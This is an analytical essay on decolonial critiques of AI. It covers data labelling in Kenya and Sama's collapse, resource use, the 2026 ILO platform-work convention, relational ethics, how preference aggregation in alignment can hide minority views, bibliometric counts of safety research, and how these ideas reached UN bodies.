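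Medical evidence also supports this. In December 2024, lawyers for moderators suing Meta in Kenya filed medical reports on 144 of them. Ian Kanyanya, a Nairobi psychiatrist, had diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder, which was severe or worse in about four out of five cases. The reports can't establish how often the job causes the illness, because people who are ill are more likely to join such a lawsuit and there was no comparison group. Still, 144 is a large number of cases among one group of former colleagues.

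Self-employed pieceworkers are harder to study. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) surveyed nearly 700 people who do data work through platforms. They averaged only 12.3 hours a week, yet three in four depended on the income to pay their bills. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a survey of more than 130 data workers. Of these, 27 earned less than $100 a month from this work, though some may have worked very few hours.

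Nobody has a reliable count of data workers. People often cite the World Bank's 2023 estimate that 154 to 435 million people do online gig work. That estimate covers more than data workers, since it includes programmers, designers and translators, but it leaves out drivers and couriers. WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* nevertheless gives it as the number of platform workers of all kinds.

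Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* that data labelling continues colonial extraction, because poor countries supply the labour while firms elsewhere keep the profits. Some of their own evidence complicates this argument, because the causes they give for low pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk affect American workers as well as Indian ones. Median pay on the piecework site, whose workers live mostly in the United States and India, was about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than the American minimum wage of $7.25. The paper attributes this to unpaid time spent looking for tasks and to work that clients rejected.

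Colonial history helps explain where some of the work goes. Pidoux and colleagues say that firms choose locations partly by labour cost and partly by old ties, as when French companies outsource to Madagascar, a French colony until 1960. Casilli helped document that trade. French clients save money because French is still used there as a result of colonial rule, which is a good example of what Quijano meant by coloniality. Venezuela fits this explanation less well. It became a major source of labellers in the late 2010s because its economy had collapsed while many educated people still had internet access. Companies go where skilled people will accept low pay, and colonialism is one of several reasons such places exist.

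### Local alternatives and lost jobs

At the time of the OpenAI contract, the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, slightly more than a junior labeller took home. But minimum wages normally apply before tax, so the real gap was smaller or may not have existed. Many Sama workers also had worse options than reception work. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about 75 percent of the firm's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum with 50 percent unemployment. Chan and colleagues report that Sama, then called Samasource, paid around $8 a day, which they accept may be a living wage in some areas.

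Sama's founder, Leila Janah, told the BBC in 2018 that paying much more would push up local housing and food prices. A raise for three dozen people in Nairobi would not have that effect, though a raise by a large employer in a small town might. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) questions Sama's claim that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years. Even if the figure is right, it only compares workers' incomes before and after, and many young people earn more after four years whoever employs them. Better evidence comes from a randomised trial by MIT economists, which found that Nairobi applicants who received training and a referral to a Sama job later had higher earnings and less unemployment than a control group. Jobs at Sama therefore probably left people better off than they would otherwise have been, but the trial doesn't show whether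 work as disturbing as OpenAI's was worth the pay.

Many workers wanted to keep even that work. Sama cancelled the OpenAI contracts in February 2022, eight months early. Perrigo reports that when managers said they didn't want to expose staff to such content again, the workers replied that the job was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other projects and lost the monthly bonus of about $70 that had supplemented their basic pay of $170. The rest lost their jobs. Pidoux and colleagues also say that data workers object to the conditions, not the work itself.

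Sama may have cancelled its work for OpenAI because of bad publicity. Sama said it left because OpenAI had asked for images that included illegal content, which OpenAI called a miscommunication. But four employees told Perrigo that the decision followed his earlier article about Sama's work for Facebook, and the chief executive announced the withdrawal internally three days after its publication. In January 2023 Sama said it would also stop moderating content for Facebook, a decision that eliminated about 200 jobs.

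Sama continued to depend on a few clients. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports the largest loss, in April 2026. In November, Sama told its creditors that it was closing down and selling its assets, and it blamed lawsuits, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026). The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm and the subject of Vota's title, had checked working conditions at Sama but not what would happen if a big client left.

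A supplier can lose a client for reasons unconnected with its workers. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI was phasing out Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, days after Meta invested billions in it and hired its founder. OpenAI had already begun to reduce its work with Scale. This is the best-supported part of the dependency argument, since the laboratory can switch suppliers within weeks but a thousand people in Nairobi can't find new jobs that fast. So a campaign against a supplier can also hurt the people it is meant to help, unless the client has to pay for notice and severance.

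### Experts and machine-generated data

AI laboratories now need less simple data work. In 2022 Anthropic began training a model with the model's own judgements of which answers were harmful, guided by written principles, instead of human labels of harm. By 2025 laboratories were also training models on mathematics and programming problems that software can check automatically. They still need people for some work, but increasingly look for doctors, lawyers and engineers who can spot errors in expert answers.

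*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses records on more than 1,000 professionals whom micro1, a Californian company, hired for data work. They earned more per hour from this work than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 percent for those with the rarest qualifications and hardest tasks, but close to zero for routine tasks. The figures come from a company that profits from this market and cover only people it accepted. They also compare each worker's pay with that worker's own salary, so a Kenyan doctor could earn a large premium and still make less than an American doing the same task.

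The picture of data workers as slum dwellers earning $2 an hour is therefore increasingly out of date for the most advanced models. Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work*, still found data workers in Kibera, so the older work hasn't disappeared. But if that work keeps shrinking, critics who now object that AI companies underpay people in poor countries may instead object that the companies no longer hire them.

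### Minerals, energy and water

AI also needs metals, land, electricity and water. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the American journalist Karen Hao argues that companies such as OpenAI resemble empires because they take these resources, along with labour, from people who have little say. Most of the world's mined cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Chile is a leading producer of copper and lithium, but phones, cars and power grids also use these metals, so it is hard to say how much of the damage from mining is due to AI. Electricity use fits the colonial pattern poorly. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States, China and Europe accounted for about 85 percent of the electricity that data centres used in 2024.

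Water caused the biggest dispute. Hao wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the district's population. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, challenged the figure. In her correction, Hao (2025) explains that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the residents' water use look a thousand times smaller than it was. The uncorrected number implied that each of the 88,000 residents used less than a glass of water a day (about 160 millilitres).

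With the right units, residents used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. According to Google's environmental report, the data centre could draw 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, about 4.5% more than residents used. Hao's book now says that it "could use more water than the entire population". She also corrected a global estimate that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. The right word was "use", because much of the water that power stations and data centres withdraw returns to its source.

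Hao and Masley still disagree about what to compare. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley puts the data centre's water use at about 22% of the city's, because the 169 litres a second is a permitted maximum and he expects actual use to be far lower. Hao replies that there is no agreed way to discount a maximum for an unbuilt data centre, and that companies may ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain. Masley's number is probably closer to what the centre would have used in a normal year, but Hao's fairly describes what Google asked Chile to allow, which people in a dry region have good reason to care about. Neither figure describes a working data centre, because Google later dropped the water-cooled design after a Chilean environmental court ordered a review of its permit.

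### What workers had won by 2026

Kenyan data workers have organised in two main groups, the African Content Moderators Union and the Data Labelers Association, whose campaign Koebler (2026) describes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. The workers' most important legal success came in September 2024, when Kenya's Court of Appeal confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear the moderators' claims against Meta, which said it didn't employ them. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the dispute was still going on in November 2026. Sama has closed, and a company in liquidation may have little money left to pay compensation.

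Governments, employers and unions at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, also adopted a treaty on decent work in the platform economy, Convention 193, on 12 June 2026. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the convention a major step for millions of workers.

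The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and it protects the self-employed as well as employees. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and must explain important decisions that go against them. Where a platform uses subcontractors, the state has to decide which company is responsible for what. Workers may leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. Valerio De Stefano, who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, thinks this should protect people from harmful online content. That is a generous reading, because the danger has to be imminent and trauma from reading about abuse usually builds up over weeks.

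The ILO convention on platform labour is weakest on pay. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and governments need only consider extending it to the self-employed. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* counts this as a significant loss that leaves freelance online workers open to piece rates below the minimum. The treaty also provides only that the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" apply. It binds only states that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't be in force before mid-2027.

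The International Labour Organization's 2026 treaty on platform work may not cover the case that made data labour famous, Sama's work for OpenAI in Kenya. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty covers, which is right for someone who labels images through a website. But the treaty defines a platform as a business that organises work through automated decision-making systems. Sama's staff had employment contracts, human managers and desks in an office, so a government could reasonably decide that Sama was an ordinary employer. In that case, Kenya's existing labour law would apply, and OpenAI, as the client, would have no duties under the treaty.

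## Why do these scholars say AI ethics and AI safety speak for the West?

Decolonial scholars say that a fairly small group in North America and Europe defines harm for AI ethics and AI safety, and everyone else has to live with the definition, much as a data labeller in Nairobi has to use a client's definition of abuse when tagging a passage. Their case is partly philosophical and partly based on counts of who publishes what.

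### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

In their 2020 paper, Mohamed and colleagues divide algorithmic coloniality into three forms. One form, "algorithmic oppression," occurs when automated systems extend an existing ranking of social groups. Their examples include hate-speech software that rated Black and queer vernacular as toxic. Its developers wanted to protect people from abuse, but such a filter can silence some of the people who are abused most.

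"Algorithmic exploitation" means that the industry takes unfair advantage of people, usually those who are already marginalised. Examples include badly paid data labour and testing unfinished systems on people with little legal protection. Research ethicists call it "ethics dumping" when an organisation moves such tests to a poorer country because the rules there are weaker. Mohamed and colleagues say that the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in American and British campaigns. The dates support this claim better for Nigeria than for Kenya, which voted nine months after Donald Trump's election and more than a year after the Brexit referendum. Mohamed and colleagues are more convincing when they ask why the firm's conduct became an international scandal only after it had affected Western democracies.

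"Algorithmic dispossession" happens when rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands. The paper's main example is a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, which India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign because they thought it ignored their interests. This is an odd example, because a government that can refuse to sign has kept some of its power. A better example in the paper is the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Other states may adopt such guidelines without having helped to write them, and then find that the rules suit countries with established AI industries.

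Mohamed and colleagues also propose three tactics for AI researchers:

- *A critical technical practice.* Engineers should question their own assumptions while they build a system, and not leave this to an ethics review at the end. The phrase comes from Philip Agre, who urged it on AI researchers in 1997. A safety engineer already checks whether a system does what "we" want. A critical engineer would also ask who "we" are.
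- *Reverse tutelage.* People at the centre should learn from people at the margins. In one case, users whom a toxicity-scoring tool had treated unfairly exposed its faults, and its developers documented improvements in later versions.
- *New political communities.* Developers should work in solidarity with the people their systems affect, instead of deciding what is good for them. The paper recommends supporting groups such as Black in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning researchers.

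These tactics are mild compared with the diagnosis. A company could adopt all of them without giving up any data, money or control. Mohamed and Isaac's jobs at DeepMind may have limited what they proposed, but the paper has a disclaimer that the views are personal, and nothing in it shows that the company interfered. Working there probably helped them reach engineers who would not have read a journal of decolonial theory.

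### A seat at the table

Png asked for more in 2022, when she wrote alone. International bodies had begun to promise "inclusive" AI governance, and she thought this could leave everything important unchanged. She calls this the "paradox of participation", a phrase from research on development projects. An organisation invites people from poorer countries, counts them and publishes their photographs, but keeps control of the agenda, the budget and the final decision. For example, a Kenyan campaign group might be able to comment on a draft about AI model transparency but not to put data workers' pay on the agenda. Png adds that such bodies often expect campaign groups to do this work unpaid.

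Png gives people and governments in the Global South three roles that would go beyond attendance. The first is to challenge rules that exclude them. Her example is a lawsuit by the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission against the Kenyan state over its national digital identity system. She also warns that governments and citizens in the South often want different things.

They would also supply expertise on local risks. Png objects to "universal notions of harm", by which she means definitions that experts draw from one setting and apply everywhere. She borrows an example from Payal Arora, South Africa's Smart ID card. An outside expert may see the card as an ordinary privacy issue, but it reminds some South Africans of the register that the apartheid government used to classify people by race. An assessor who didn't know this might not understand why people distrust the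 card.

The last role is to offer other models of governance. Png mentions programmes in Brazil, Mexico and India that directly involve citizens in budgeting or in checking on officials. Png also mentions coalitions of states such as the Group of 77, which are very different. The Group of 77 includes the government that the Nubian Rights Forum took to court, so giving the Group more power wouldn't necessarily give the Forum any.

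Png argues that the people at the site of a harm are the ones who understand what would solve it. This is persuasive for harms that have already happened, such as a faulty identity system, though even there the people affected may disagree. It helps less with dangers nobody has lived through, such as an AI system that escapes human control, because governments have to rely on experiments, models and argument to address them. Png doesn't dismiss such dangers. She lists "runaway AI" among the concerns of the dominant debate and says Southern writers add to that list.

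### The rational individual and the relational person

Some decolonial scholars trace the problem to Western philosophy's view of a human being as an individual who reasons. They argue that AI researchers built this view into their machines and then into their ethics. Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist then a researcher at Harvard, made this argument in 2020. According to the abstract of *From Rationality to Relationality* in The Living Library, he holds that AI's development "has depended on the traditional Western view of personhood as rationality".

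Mhlambi's alternative is ubuntu, a family of ideas from sub-Saharan Africa often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. On this view, people deserve respect as members of a community, not for their capacity to reason. Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) summarises his conclusion that the harms of automated decisions are violations of this relational personhood. A bank that turns down a loan by algorithm may have applied its rule consistently to every applicant, but someone who thinks in terms of ubuntu would also ask how the refusal affects the applicant's family and neighbourhood, and whether the bank knows anything about them.

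In practice, this difference affects consent. Privacy law usually asks whether each person agreed to the use of their data. University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) points out that data about one person also affects others, and that its value comes from combining many people's records. A woman who sends her DNA to a testing company also reveals part of her brother's, and she can't consent for him. Mhlambi also expects ubuntu to change the pace of development. He said in an interview reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that building AI would often be slow, because seeking fairness and consensus takes time, and that this was fine.

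Abeba Birhane reached a similar position in 2021 through a different argument. She disputes the claim that data and mathematics are neutral, which she calls a "veneer of objectivity" in a passage quoted in *Against Relationality*, an essay that criticises her approach. A model trained on past decisions turns past inequality into numbers that look like facts. Birhane would therefore begin with the experience of the people a system harms most, and only then ask what fairness requires. Engineers usually choose a definition of fairness first and then check whether the system meets it.

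The contrast between a rational West and a relational South is oversimplified. *The Ubuntu Way*, an article on health research, traces the Western view to Aristotle's definition of a human being as a rational animal. But Aristotle also called humans political animals who can't live well outside a community, and Western feminists have spent decades developing an ethics based on care and dependence. African scholars have made related points. *Beyond the Algorithm*, which applies ubuntu to medical AI, treats the idea as a philosophical resource, not a description of what Africans "really believe", and says that Western thought has relational traditions too. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns against treating ubuntu as Africa's only contribution to ethics.

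*Whose responsibility?*, a review of African work on responsible AI, reports that many scholars object to global guidelines presenting fairness, transparency and privacy as universal when they mostly come from liberal individualism. This is a fair description of the guidelines' origins, but it doesn't show that the principles are wrong for Africans. In the Worldcoin case, for example, a Kenyan judge used the individual rights to privacy and consent to protect poor Kenyans from a foreign company. A relational ethic is also risky, because somebody has to speak for the community, and a chief or a husband may agree to something that a young woman would have refused. In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Tiribelli (2023) sensibly addresses this by keeping the principle of autonomy but redefining it using both ubuntu and Western theories of relational autonomy, so that damage to the relationships a person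 depends on also counts as damage to the person.

### Whose preferences does a chatbot learn?

The philosophical dispute becomes technical in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the standard approach "preferentist". Its supporters assume that preferences represent a person's values well enough, that a number can express how strongly a person prefers each outcome, and that a well-aligned system should make that number as high as possible. When a system serves many people, it should maximise their combined score:

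U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is the first person's score for outcome x, and w₁ is that person's weight. The formula comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if every person and the AI obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the AI's scores must be a weighted sum of people's scores. He argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would be should treat every position as equally likely.

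Anyone the company doesn't ask gets a weight of zero, as everyone outside the United States did with Anthropic's early chatbot. A wider pool of raters would help, but averaging can still hide a minority. Suppose a young woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job in a distant city. Reply A tells her the decision is hers alone, and reply B suggests she talk to her family first. A company asks 100 raters to score both replies from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

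| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from each of 80 raters in the majority | 8 | 6 |
| Score from each of 20 raters in the minority | 1 | 8 |
| Average of all 100 scores | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Raters who prefer this reply | 80 | 20 |

Reply A wins on average, although a fifth of the raters find it nearly unacceptable and the rest would be fairly content with B. If the company trains one model to earn the highest score, the model will give reply A to everybody, including people who share the minority's view. The result also depends on which raters the company hires. With 23 from the minority and 77 from the majority, B would win by 6.46 to 6.39.

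Real training often discards more information than this. Raters usually just pick the better reply, so the data doesn't record how strongly the minority objects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual method amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. With only two options, that is a majority vote. Reply A wins by 80 to 20, and it would still win with 23 raters in the minority.

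A company could treat the minority better with a different rule, such as choosing the reply whose lowest score is highest. Here that is B, which nobody scores below 6. But this assumes the scores reflect what is good for the people who gave them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who argued that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Some of the 20 raters may favour B because they value family, and others because their families never let them decide anything. The scores don't separate the two groups, so a rule that gives extra weight to the minority could also strengthen the pressure on some of its members.

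A developer could have the chatbot learn who is asking and adjust its advice, which would solve part of the problem but risk stereotyping. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, apply the concept of algorithmic coloniality to alignment and warn against treating "Global South users" as a block with fixed preferences. A well-paid programmer and a content moderator in the same country may have little in common. Zhang and Lu would give more say to the people most exposed to a system's harms, whatever their nationality. They describe this as a way of thinking about alignment more than a design, and they don't explain how a laboratory would measure exposure or settle disagreements among those exposed.

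The critique also partly misdescribes what laboratories do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that companies usually ask raters whether a reply is helpful, harmless and truthful, not whether they personally like it. A rater may therefore prefer a rude joke and still mark it down. Under this system, whoever defines "harmless" has more influence than the raters who apply the definition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by an AI system to negotiate these standards, with different standards for different kinds of system. These researchers work at universities such as MIT and Cambridge, so a reader can reach this conclusion without decolonial theory. But decolonial theory gives a reason to be cautious about this remedy, because Png's paradox applies to negotiations over a chatbot's rules as much as to an international summit.

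### Counting the authors and their subjects

Counts of guidelines and policies are the first evidence of who writes the agenda. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, cite a 2020 list of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, of which 58 percent came from Europe and North America. Png also gives 58 percent and puts Africa's share at 1.4 percent, at a time when Africa had about 17 percent of the world's people. She credits a different inventory, but three of 214 initiatives is 1.4 percent, so both sources may be using the same count.

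The gap is too large to dismiss, but the figures are old, and they measure the number of initiatives rather than their influence, so a two-page pledge counts as much as a major law. About 40 percent of the initiatives also fall outside Europe, North America and Africa, so the figures don't suggest that the West wrote everything.

In a much larger study, *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro examined 69,290 papers to see whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics had accepted the papers between 2020 and 2025. Their theory comes from the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West takes one kind of person, the white and well-off man, to stand for all humanity. They also repeat a claim that the AI safety movement descends from eugenics, though their counts don't depend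 on it. To their credit, they state which results would count against each of their expectations.

They used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to classify each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A related model then reread the safety and ethics candidates, removed those in which the topic was only a side note, and recorded each paper's methods, the harms it mentioned and what it said about race.

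| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed papers, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all accepted papers | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 | 5–7% throughout |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Names Black or African-diaspora communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Of the 254 papers in either field that focus on race, only 3 describe racial harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that safety measures had caused the harm. For instance, attempts to make language models less toxic worked badly for speakers of African American English, yet the researchers presented this as an ethics problem. Mohamed and colleagues had pointed out the same fault in hate-speech software. These papers are the study's best evidence that the division between the two fields does harm,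 because a safety team that reads only safety papers could miss damage caused by its own methods.

Some of the other numbers depend heavily on definitions. Silva and Oduro told the model to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem in advanced models. They admit that this makes their finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction". They say their count of safety papers mentioning race doesn't depend on these labels, but it clearly does, because the model had already moved most work on racial bias out of the safety group. The gap between 11 and 78 percent also depends on a definition. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper about preventing mass death from a biological weapon could be left out of the count.

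The models processed only abstracts, so they missed papers that discuss race only in the main text. The corpus also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears. Using a language model to classify the papers is a smaller problem. Labels from another company's model agreed well with the originals on race and harm, though less well on which papers belonged in the study. Where the labels differed, one of the researchers checked by hand and sided with the original in 96 of 131 cases.

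Two results don't match what either side usually says. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist, deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most safety papers dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. That work may help to protect against catastrophe, but the field doesn't seem obsessed with the end of the world. The model classed just 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers, or 1 percent, as mainly about the Global South or decolonial perspectives. Critics who say that AI ethics also neglects the South can cite that figure.

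Silva and Oduro counted research topics rather than researchers' nationalities, so their study can't show how many safety researchers are Western. It is better evidence of priorities, and company policies support it on this point. Silva and Oduro report that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do.

### Does a narrow group of authors make a risk Western?

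None of these counts can show that a risk threatens only the West, because where a claim comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. If an AI system helped someone make a contagious virus, the virus would spread to Lagos and Lima regardless of who had first warned of it, and it would probably kill more people where hospitals have fewer beds. Similarly, rich countries produced most of the early climate science, but climate change also worsens flooding in Bangladesh.

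A narrow group of authors is more likely to leave things out, though. Anthony and colleagues describe how Tanzania's government wanted to use AI to decide which roads to repair. The existing algorithms failed because their developers had trained them on smooth American and European roads, so researchers had to build a new dataset by hand. The developers had overlooked dirt roads without meaning to exclude Tanzania, and the people who list the dangers of AI can likewise overlook dangers they never face.

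Authors also build their own judgements into how they weigh risks. Anthony and colleagues give the example of a model that screens for tuberculosis. Its developers must decide whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case, and the right answer may depend on how many clinics can do a second test. Similarly, a health minister in a poor country could agree with Western safety researchers that AI might one day cause a pandemic, but disagree with them about priorities and spend this year's money on malaria.

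Critics go wrong when they move from "they left out our harms" to "their harms aren't real". Mohamed and colleagues don't do this, since they call the safety of human-level AI a critical issue. Silva and Oduro come closer to it when they conclude that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their study didn't measure severity, so it can't support that conclusion.

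If narrow authorship were enough to discredit a list of AI's dangers, it would also discredit much of the critics' own work. Mohamed and colleagues wrote from London and Oxford. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), including Birhane, found in their review *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* that even research on data justice had begun with mostly Anglo-European ideas. Many of the harms that critics call Southern are also not confined to the South. Anthony and colleagues say that marginalised people in Europe and North America may suffer them too.

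A better test is to give the evidence on AI's dangers to researchers from regions the original authors left out, and see which risks they keep, add or rank lower. Segun and colleagues did something close to this when they applied the International AI Safety Report to Africa.

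## How did these ideas reach the United Nations?

At least two people who describe the AI industry in colonial terms have advised the head of the United Nations. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a 38-member advisory body on AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists Abeba Birhane, who wrote about the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa, and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI researcher. The body also includes James Manyika of Google as co-chair, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

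In September 2024 the group published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The General Assembly set up both in 2025, so Birhane and Ndiaye helped create the venues where developing countries now debate AI. It is unclear how much they contributed, because the report was issued on behalf of all the group's members, including the company executives. Its best-known finding is that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. This supports the critics' complaint about who sets the agenda, though that complaint doesn't depend on a theory of colonialism.

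### What the advisers said

While he was a member, Ndiaye told UN News in an interview, "The biggest threat for me is colonization" (*AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*, 2024). He meant that large foreign companies might impose their systems across the continent and leave no room for local ones. He said that multinationals already owned most of the data generated in Africa, and that most African AI experts worked elsewhere. He also feared that companies would secretly test new combinations of AI and biotechnology, such as implanted chips, on Africans. But he expected AI to help with farming and the shortage of health workers, and to make African cultures better known.

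By September 2026, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye was warning of "colonial AI". According to Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026), he defined historical colonialism as control of resources, knowledge and the terms of exchange, and said that all three were present in African AI. His definition fits both Quijano's work, which has control of knowledge as one of its themes, and dependency theory, which centres on the terms of exchange. Fudan University's *Seydina Moussa Ndiaye* (2026) describes him as a core expert in drafting the African Union's AI strategy. His position is closer to that of a minister who wants a local industry than to that of Couldry and Mejias, who object to data extraction, whoever does it.

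Birhane's experience shows the limits of a UN platform. In July 2025 she gave a keynote at AI for Good, the annual summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. She wrote afterwards that, shortly before she spoke, the organisers had made her remove references to Palestine and a slide about Meta's use of pirated data. This is an example of what Png calls the paradox of participation. In 2022 Png listed the Secretary-General's digital office and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, among the bodies that promised inclusion. She concluded that such initiatives had not yet found an adequate way to correct imbalances of power.

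Other links are weaker. Paola Ricaurte, who applied Quijano's coloniality to data, belongs to two UNESCO expert networks on AI ethics. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the panel's 40 members, and Ricaurte, Birhane, Couldry, Mejias, Mohamed and Png are not among them. However, two panel members have worked with Couldry or Mohamed. Sonia Livingstone is Couldry's colleague at the London School of Economics and wrote a book with him in 2007, and Vukosi Marivate and Shakir Mohamed both helped to found the Deep Learning Indaba. Ideas could have reached the panel through these ties, but the ties don't show that any did. Livingstone is best known for research on children and the internet, so the panel's findings on child safety are more likely to reflect her influence than anything about colonialism.

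### Words in UN reports

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, came close to the language of data colonialism in its 2019 *Digital Economy Report*. It warned that countries could become "mere providers of raw data" to platforms and then have to pay for the "digital intelligence" made from it. It repeated the warning in 2021.

UNCTAD's sentence is closer to dependency theory than to the work of Couldry and Mejias, though it resembles both. Prebisch, who helped pioneer dependency theory, was UNCTAD's first secretary-general, and an economist trained in that tradition could write the sentence by taking a claim about copper and replacing "copper" with "data". Couldry and Mejias would be less likely to write it because they reject the comparison of data to a raw material.

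The special rapporteurs on racism, independent experts who report to the UN, have been more direct about colonialism. In 2019 Tendayi Achiume, then the rapporteur, published *Global extractivism and racial equality*, which traced racial inequality in mining and other resource industries to colonial rule. In 2020 she examined racial discrimination in digital technologies. Because rapporteurs don't need governments to approve their wording, their reports are poor evidence of what governments think.

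UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is better evidence, because all 193 member states adopted it. It includes the idea that "every human belongs to a greater whole", which sounds like ubuntu. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who later joined the Secretary-General's advisory body, chaired the group that drafted the text. Her role makes an African source plausible, but many religions and philosophies teach something similar.

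The scientific panel's report of July 2026 comes closest to dependency theory. It warns that most states remain "dependent on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt" to local conditions, and it mentions "cultural or linguistic erasure". But it attributes the concentration of AI mainly to economics, because only a few organisations can afford the computing power needed to train the most powerful systems. A decolonial scholar could accept this and still ask why those organisations are located where they are. History would be part of the answer for the United States, but it would be harder to apply to China, which the panel says has 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

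### The campaign networks

Campaign groups offer a route that is easier to trace, because they send the UN signed and dated texts. Five networks matter most here:

- *IT for Change*, in Bengaluru, India, researches data policy, digital trade and gender, and is a leading member of the Global Digital Justice Forum.
- *The Just Net Coalition*, which activists formed in New Delhi in 2014, campaigns against corporate control of the internet.
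- *Third World Network*, based in Penang, Malaysia, has followed trade, patent and climate negotiations since the 1980s and briefs officials from developing countries.
- *The Association for Progressive Communications (APC)* works on human rights and technology. It has 73 member organisations and 44 associates in 74 countries, according to APC and Derechos Digitales (2025).
- *Tierra Común* connects scholars and activists, many of them Latin American. It is the one network here that Couldry, Mejias and Ricaurte founded themselves, and it works mainly through research and discussion.

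Two coalitions of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, lobbied the UN over the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Forum has 45 organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). The Forum already had experience of UN negotiations. During the 2024 talks on the Global Digital Compact, it replied publicly to technologists who feared that the Compact would centralise control of the internet.

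The coalitions overlap somewhat with the UN's advisers. Mohamed Farahat, an Egyptian lawyer on the Secretary-General's advisory body, had consulted for CIPESA, an African digital policy group that belongs to the Alliance.

Before the Dialogue, its organisers invited written answers to a questionnaire. The Global South Alliance submitted its answers, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), on 30 April. The Alliance complained that poorer countries supply raw materials and cheap labour but can't move up the AI value chain, and that companies test experimental systems where no rules exist. It also asked the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and address harms people already suffer, such as exploitation in data work.

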